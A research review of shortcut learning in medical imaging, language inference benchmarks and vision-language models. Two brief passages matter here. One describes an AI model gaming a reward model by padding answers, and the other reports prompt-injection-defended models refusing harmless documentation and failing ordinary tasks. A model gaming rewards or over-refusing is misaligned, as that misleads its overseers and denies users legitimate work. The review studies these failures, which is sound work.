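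Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers built detectors from public X-ray collections, taking the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that such detectors did very well on new images from the training sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps and edited X-rays linked the detectors' answers to features such as text markers at the edge of the image.

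A cruder test is to hide the lungs in a chest X-ray. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy patients after the lungs were removed from the images. Sourget and colleagues ran similar tests for five other conditions on PadChest, a Spanish collection. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. New networks trained with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

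Not all of this is evidence of shortcuts. An enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid can collect at their edge. A network that has only seen whole X-rays may also do badly on images of the lungs alone because they are unfamiliar. But these explanations don't easily account for pneumonia, which infects the lungs themselves. Some medical networks do rely on the relevant part of the image. When Sourget and colleagues removed the optic disc from photographs of the eye, the performance of networks trained to detect glaucoma fell to roughly chance.

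### Age, sex and race

Networks can also infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from an X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether networks use this information to diagnose disease. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston for four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Simple classifiers trained on the frozen networks' internal features could easily predict demographic attributes.

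The networks' error rates also differed between groups. For errors that would delay treatment, such as missing a disease, Yang and colleagues found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The gaps tended to be larger in networks from which an attribute was easier to decode. For age, the correlation was 0.82 on the task of recognizing an X-ray with no abnormality.

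Yang and colleagues caution that a network may encode an attribute without using it. Their evidence that networks use the attributes they encode is weaker than the evidence from Zech and colleagues, who directly changed the link between hospital and disease. Young and old patients differ in how often they have each disease and in how their X-rays look, so a network could have unequal error rates across age groups even if it did not use age itself.

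Several training methods that rebalance the groups or remove demographic information nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared gaps in Boston with gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In three of them, a small gap in Boston was only weakly associated with a small gap elsewhere, and in five it was associated with a larger gap elsewhere.

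Choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to decode gave smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. So decodability can be a useful warning sign, even though it doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute. But removing every trace of an attribute is not always right. Sex, for example, is a risk factor for breast cancer.

### When asthma seemed to protect patients

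A correlation can hold at every hospital and still be dangerous to act on. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Rich Caruana and colleagues explained the case in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The model had estimated the first of these two probabilities, but the decision to send someone home depends on the second:

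$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

The rule would hold up in an in-distribution test, and in a test at another hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. But if doctors follow the rule, they withhold the care that made it true, so using the model causes the distribution shift that makes the rule fail.

The most accurate model in the 1990s project was a neural network. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones, and they had no good way to check. Caruana and colleagues proposed models in which a doctor can see what each feature contributes, and so can spot the asthma effect and correct it.

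Treatment can leave a visible shortcut in images too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on the drain could miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment.

### Medical vision-language models

Newer medical systems often combine images with text. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with an image. Removing the images lowered the score of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, from 80.89% to 67.56% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on questions from the journal *JAMA*.

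Those scores could mean that the case descriptions contain enough information to answer the questions. Gu and colleagues selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.28% on them with the image and 37.71% without it, where guessing would give 20%. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. The original set of options had evidently helped the model, either because some combinations of options make one of them more likely to be correct or because the model had seen the questions in training.

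A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers, and so could have scored at most 16.7% on the new versions. GPT-5 must therefore have used the image in many cases. The new images may also have been harder to read, which could explain some of the drop.

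A model can use the image and still detect the wrong thing in it. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 2026) tested whether four vision-language models could distinguish X-rays with tuberculosis from others. When they kept the tuberculosis images the same but replaced the healthy comparison patients with patients who had other illnesses, the AUC fell by 0.075 to 0.306. In a Vietnamese collection, the three models built for medicine tended to rank patients with pneumonia or a lung tumour as more likely to have tuberculosis than patients who had it. This would be expected if the models were partly detecting abnormal lungs in general. The text descriptions may have contributed, since one of those used for "no tuberculosis" described a normal X-ray.

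In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the chest-drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and trained 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal features at different depths, to detect pneumothorax. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, compared with 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without for an older network.

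MedCLIP may still rely on the drain despite the small gap. Within each subgroup, patients with and without pneumothorax have the same drain status, so the drain cannot help tell them apart. A model that relied only on the drain would score about 0.5 in both subgroups and show no gap.

Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on how the probes' confidence changes across the network's layers. In the later layers, the probes were more confident about X-rays with drains than about those without, even when the patient had no pneumothorax. This is consistent with a drain shortcut, but they measured confidence as the distance from a probability of 0.5 in either direction, so the result doesn't show whether the drain made the probes more likely to predict pneumothorax.

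Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used probes to recover clues to an X-ray's source from the frozen features of several networks. They note that the clues came from the way the collection was organized, so they might not identify hospitals. A successful probe also doesn't show whether a diagnosis depends on the clues it finds. Testing whether MedCLIP relies on drains would require changing only the drain in an X-ray and seeing whether the answer changes. Even comparing X-rays with and without drains requires reliable labels, which the NIH collection lacks. An algorithm had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images marked "no drain", three had one.

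## Which shortcuts do language models take?

Researchers have been able to test language models for shortcuts more directly than models that classify X-rays, because changing one word in a sentence is easier than removing a chest drain from an X-ray without changing anything else. Many of the early tests used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".

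### Tests that a model can pass by reading half the question

That pair comes from the instructions for SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers' habits often revealed the label. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

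Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and their classifier did better than always giving the most common label on six. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system scored 80.6%.

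Models given both sentences may not rely on these clues. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the clues. But a model that used nothing else would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, so this one must have used the premise as well.

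The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which may mean the models leave similar clues.

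### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They generated 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, to test three versions of the rule:

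- *Lexical overlap:* the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order.
- *Subsequence:* the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced".
- *Constituent:* the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as "the artist slept" is in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Each version of the rule gives the right answer for half of its sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then state of the art. All four were nearly always right on the pairs where the rule works. On the other pairs they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

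Using the overlap rule added little to the models' training error. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut and keeping the first. That leaves 128 exceptions among several hundred thousand training examples.

BERT still fails this test with ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% on the lexical-overlap exceptions, with a standard deviation of almost ten points. Large general-purpose models do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured 82% on the whole of HANS for GPT-4o and 52% for BERT. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to the strongest current models. Small recent models can still fail. Gemma 3 1B scored about 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared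 Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

A model can score higher on HANS without reasoning better. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so GPT-4o answered "not entailed" more often, which improves accuracy on the HANS exceptions but reduces it on other examples.

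Scores on MultiNLI itself have also become hard to interpret. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 errors by Llama 3.1 405B and found some ambiguity in every one. Further gains might only mean closer agreement with the original annotators.

### Choosing the answer that contains "not"

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

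On a task that requires choosing which of two assumptions completes an argument, BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. But the word "not" could give away some of the answers. In 64% of the examples, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the argument.

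Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test example with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each cue word accompanied right and wrong answers equally often. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. They conclude that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. Their conclusion is convincing for BERT as they trained it, but the training set had only 1,210 examples, so the result is weak evidence of what BERT could have learned from better data.

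### Shortcuts in general-purpose models

Users often give a general-purpose model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The model can pick up a shortcut from those examples even though its parameters don't change. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on classification and extraction tasks. It tested GPT-2 and OPT, which are now very old, with simple shortcuts such as letters or signs.

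*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on HANS, with and without three random MultiNLI examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy without the examples first, then with them. The HANS columns cover only the cases where the overlap rule is wrong.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% → 83.9% | 100.0% → 99.3% | 73.5% → 71.3% | 80.0% → 92.0% |
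| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% → 61.7% | 83.8% → 38.7% | 58.3% → 23.3% | 40.2% → 9.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% → 57.8% | 40.7% → 3.6% | 53.8% → 3.1% | 34.9% → 1.6% |

The examples left LLaMA2's MultiNLI score unchanged but cut its accuracy on the exceptions to almost zero. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored only a third on MultiNLI, so the model wasn't simply doing that. Three random examples can hardly teach a model about word overlap, so they probably brought out a tendency it already had. GPT-4 was much less affected, but its MultiNLI accuracy without examples fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truism such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypotheses.

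Some shortcuts come from a model's pretraining data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models from three families were more likely to accept a hypothesis if their training data probably contained it, regardless of the premise. This resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut, but the models did not need NLI training to acquire it.

Sentence structure can also become a cue, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines links between structure and subject area. If most training questions of the form "Where is X located?" are about geography, the form alone predicts the subject. A model could then respond to the form with a place name, even if a place name no longer fits the meaning of the words. To test for this, researchers can change the meaning while keeping the structure, and vice versa.

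A cue can also be a single word about a patient. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a language model whether hospital discharge summaries indicated each of 16 diseases, and changed only one word that stated the patient's gender. The answers changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although they should have stayed the same because the rest of the evidence did. This alone doesn't establish that the model associates these diseases with one gender, because small models like those tested (7 to 8 billion parameters) may also change their answers after other small edits. Swapping a neutral word would show how often that happens.

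### Word problems with the numbers removed

Stronger models can also be sensitive to irrelevant words. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no word problems about probability and causation. Each problem describes which variables affect which and usually gives some probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered 84.4% of the problems correctly, or 93.5% with extended reasoning.

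CLADDER's problems contain shortcuts. For one common type of problem, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the answer. A random forest, which is much simpler than a language model, scored 87% using superficial features like these.

Clarke and colleagues removed the description of the causal relations and background conditions from CLADDER problems, although a valid solution needs both. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points across five leading models. Removing some or all of the probabilities had a larger effect, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models had probably seen CLADDER problems in training and learned the patterns of the problem generator.

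Their evidence for shortcuts is better than their evidence for where the shortcuts came from. They infer the models' exposure to the data from how widely people have copied it. They also expect a sound reasoner to fall to 50% without the numbers. This is too strict because some causal descriptions settle the answer by themselves, for instance when one variable cannot affect the other, as their own analysis of the generator shows.

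The effect of single words is harder to dismiss. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical problem, its accuracy was 8%, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised it to nearly 100%. Extended reasoning may remove much of this fragility, since it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on this type of problem from 74.9% to 99.1%.

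Training on the task can make the shortcuts worse. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on CLADDER problems. The models started at 52% to 64%, and all passed 94% after 16,000 examples. Versions trained on 4,000 examples scored only 59% to 72% on CounterBench, a similar test from another group. The GPT models scored even lower on CounterBench, around 50%. The random forest scored 79.1% there, so it is doubtful that the GPT models had learned the same patterns.

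### Shortcuts in the training signal

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores. Length and formatting are obvious candidates for shortcuts. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time because it usually contains more of what they asked for. A reward model that measured only length would predict 60% of new comparisons correctly. But a language model trained on those scores could raise them by padding its answers, and longer answers would then stop being more informative. As with the asthma rule, using the reward model would break the correlation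 it depended on. Testing the reward model on pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths would reveal the shortcut.

Safety training can also teach models to rely on surface cues. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI agent reads while it works. On 97 ordinary tasks, the original Llama 3 8B produced a valid first action 96.9% of the time. Two versions given different kinds of defensive training did so 22.7% and 52.6% of the time. Before its first action, the agent had read only its instructions and the task, so there was no attack to resist.

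The most direct evidence that the defended versions respond to surface cues comes from 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation with phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original model refused none of them, while the two defended versions refused 70.5% and 24.6%. The failures at the first step are harder to interpret, because most of those in the worse-affected version were malformed outputs rather than refusals, and it still completed 80.4% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the original. A third defended model, released by Meta, produced a valid first action 94.8% of the time, so defensive training doesn't necessarily cause frequent failures at the first step.

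### Is any single-word correlation legitimate?

Calling "not" a spurious feature in an argument test seems reasonable, but it is less obvious what to call "amazing" in a film review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Meaning depends on how words combine, and "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. For a task with two labels, they require

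$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } x_i$$

They also show how easily data can violate this condition. Suppose a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain "amazing" and draws new ones. Positive examples then make up $1/(2-r)$ of the examples that contain the word. If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, and about 1,400 examples with the word are enough to put it two standard errors above 50%. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the bias easier to detect. In SNLI, even words like "for", "to" and "there" had strong statistical links with a label.

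Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these correlations differ in kind. Suppose reviewers mostly like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

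Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can affect a label without being correlated with it. In this grammar, a sentence expresses its sentiment either directly ("is delicious") or through a negation ("isn't disappointing"). If positive and negative sentences are equally common and 10% of each use negation, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time. To make both the adjective and the negation uninformative, half of all sentences would have to be negated. Even then, changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment. A word such as "pizza" can also be correlated with the label without affecting it.

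Eisenstein makes the better case that not every such correlation should be called spurious. But Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful when the aim is just to classify real reviews. They want to remove the correlation when the aim is to test understanding, and their standard makes sense for that purpose because a model that only counts positive words shouldn't pass. Their statistical test also doesn't require knowledge of the task to find suspicious words, although deciding which of those words matter requires the knowledge that Eisenstein asks for.

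*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) takes a position between the two. It separates features that have no effect on the label from those that affect it but don't determine it on their own, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation is of the second kind, because a model would make mistakes if it ignored "not" or if it always treated the word as a sign of contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the link between negation and contradiction appears in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. A model should therefore take the word into account without relying on that link.

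## Do larger models and broader training data reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Many of the failures described so far come from models trained on a single narrow dataset. A broader dataset should contain counterexamples to any one shortcut. For example, photographs from the whole web include some cows on beaches, and a larger model may learn better from such rare pictures. On this optimistic view, shortcuts are mainly a problem of small models and small datasets.

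The evidence could support only part of that view. Scale might make failures rarer without removing their cause, and the remaining failures would still follow the associations in the training data.

### Pretraining and rare exceptions

Before developers fine-tune a language model on a task, they usually pretrain it on a large amount of general text. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretraining makes models rely less on shortcuts. They fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. A BERT model with no pretraining scored 49.9%, about chance. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and a larger pretrained BERT scored 71.4%. The large version of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as the larger BERT but was pretrained on ten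 times as much text, scored 77.1%.

To test whether pretraining alone had taught the models enough about language to reject the overlap rule, Tu and colleagues removed exceptions to the rule from the fine-tuning data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. (McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, found 261.) Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. After they deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs did no harm. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, the models had probably been learning from pairs with partial overlap too.

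Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from exceptions, but they still needed exceptions to learn from. Models also need more exceptions to overcome some shortcuts than others. In a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, 247 pairs contradict the rule that two questions with the same words mean the same thing. On a test of such pairs, pretrained models scored 36% to 43%, and BERT without pretraining scored 41%. The sentences in this test are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. Even models trained on 12,000 of its pairs reached only about 90%, whereas models trained on HANS pairs quickly reached 100%.

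These models are small by current standards. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got every lexical-overlap exception right without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. A model may therefore be able to learn from broad text alone that the overlap rule is wrong. However, HANS is public, so GPT-4 may have seen it during training, which could also explain the result.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data as well, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted data but loses far more accuracy. To separate robustness from accuracy, they define effective robustness:

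$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from 78 ordinary ImageNet models. One of their shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of pictures that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

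In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity in more than 3,000 models. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on the original distribution and rescaled both axes. The points lay close to a straight line for several kinds of shift, including satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

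The line doesn't show that accurate models avoid shortcuts, because ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in many small ways and does not reverse any particular spurious feature. The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that models for detecting tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that more accurate models do worse under shift.

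Training on more data made some of the models Taori and colleagues tested slightly more robust than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. A model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. The amount of data alone therefore could not explain the gains.

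### Why CLIP departed from the line

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the web. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without labelled examples of the task, by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a flamingo". CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half as much as most ImageNet models.

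CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which difference mattered for robustness. They recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the photographs with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

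Next they changed the images and removed most of the language from training. They took a network pretrained without captions on 15 million photographs from Flickr and fine-tuned it on those whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models also had similar effective robustness. Neither the wording of the captions used at test time nor the loss function explained CLIP's advantage.

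Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, which they describe as more diverse. Their experiments support the claim about the training distribution better than the claim about diversity. The team compared ImageNet with Flickr photographs, which also differ in other ways, and did not vary diversity alone.

### Animals in unusual places

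Broad training data may also include pictures like those in the test, which would make the shift smaller for CLIP than for an ImageNet model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, cite evidence that CLIP's training data included earlier robustness benchmarks. They built a new test, CounterAnimal, from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the background of each photograph, then used one CLIP model to choose an easy and a hard background for each of 45 kinds of animal. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

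The selection inflates that model's drop, so the results for other models are more informative. LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned images from the web, and the number after each name is the approximate number of image-caption pairs.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
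| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, larger still | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Larger models had smaller drops. Five times as much data of the same kind made little difference, but carefully filtered data helped. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of images matters more than their number.

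Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in this test. But they chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage. Some CLIP and ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs also differ little on the hard ones. For example, the CLIP model trained on DataComp scored 1.6 points lower than ConvNeXt-L on the hard photographs.

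The drop may also have causes other than the background. Flamingos in the sky, for example, have a different pose from flamingos standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid different regions of each photograph from a CLIP model to see which ones its answer depended on. They attributed only 6.2% of its errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones to the background. Most errors confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Their method may miss cases where the model relies mainly on the animal but the background changes a close decision. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that isolating the animal from its background left the drop almost unchanged for two of the stronger CLIP models, at about 10 and 6 points, so background reliance can't explain most of the drop in those two models.

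### SpuriVerse

Many newer systems answer questions about images in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test of shortcuts for these models from the mistakes of one of them, GPT-4o:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious feature, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one type of error, an umbrella leads a model to say that it is raining on a sunny day.
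3. For each accepted error, they wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without.
4. They generated ten images from each description.
5. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored 30 points or more higher without the feature.

SpuriVerse contains 124 original images and 1,240 generated images with a spurious feature. The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the originals, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

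These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because every original image is one that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The 124 cases are 0.2% of the questions that Yang and colleagues started with, but the filters may have missed other shortcuts, so that figure doesn't show how common shortcuts are. All 15 models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been superseded, and scores on tests built from one model's errors can rise quickly as models improve. On another such test, made from pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, Taori and colleagues found that each further point of ImageNet accuracy brought a gain of at least 8 points.

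Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated images for some of the spurious features and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original SpuriVerse images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned to ignore misleading features in general. It may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse but usually right elsewhere. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, with accuracy of 64.8% on the original images and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

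### Does scale remove the cause?

There is good evidence that failures become rarer with scale. *From What to How* (2025) also reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, and that larger versions are more robust still. If scale also removed the cause of these failures, the remaining errors should no longer follow the associations in the training data.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested for this directly. They counted how often pairs of words appeared together in the captions of LAION-400M and compared the result with chance, using pointwise mutual information:

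$$\text{pmi}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The value is zero if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and higher if they appear together more often. This distinguishes words that are rarely paired from words that are rare individually. Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with something else, and tested whether CLIP models could identify the object.

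Accuracy rose with the pair's mutual information (correlation 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the most strongly associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%. Image generators may draw unusual combinations less well, which could explain some of this gap. But Qu and Xie found a similar effect when they pasted a small picture of a second object into real photographs, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

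Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on the generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest, so increasing model size barely weakened the dependence on co-occurrence. Broader data is also unlikely to cover every missing combination, because the 21,718 words that Qu and Xie studied form about 236 million pairs, and many images contain more than two things.

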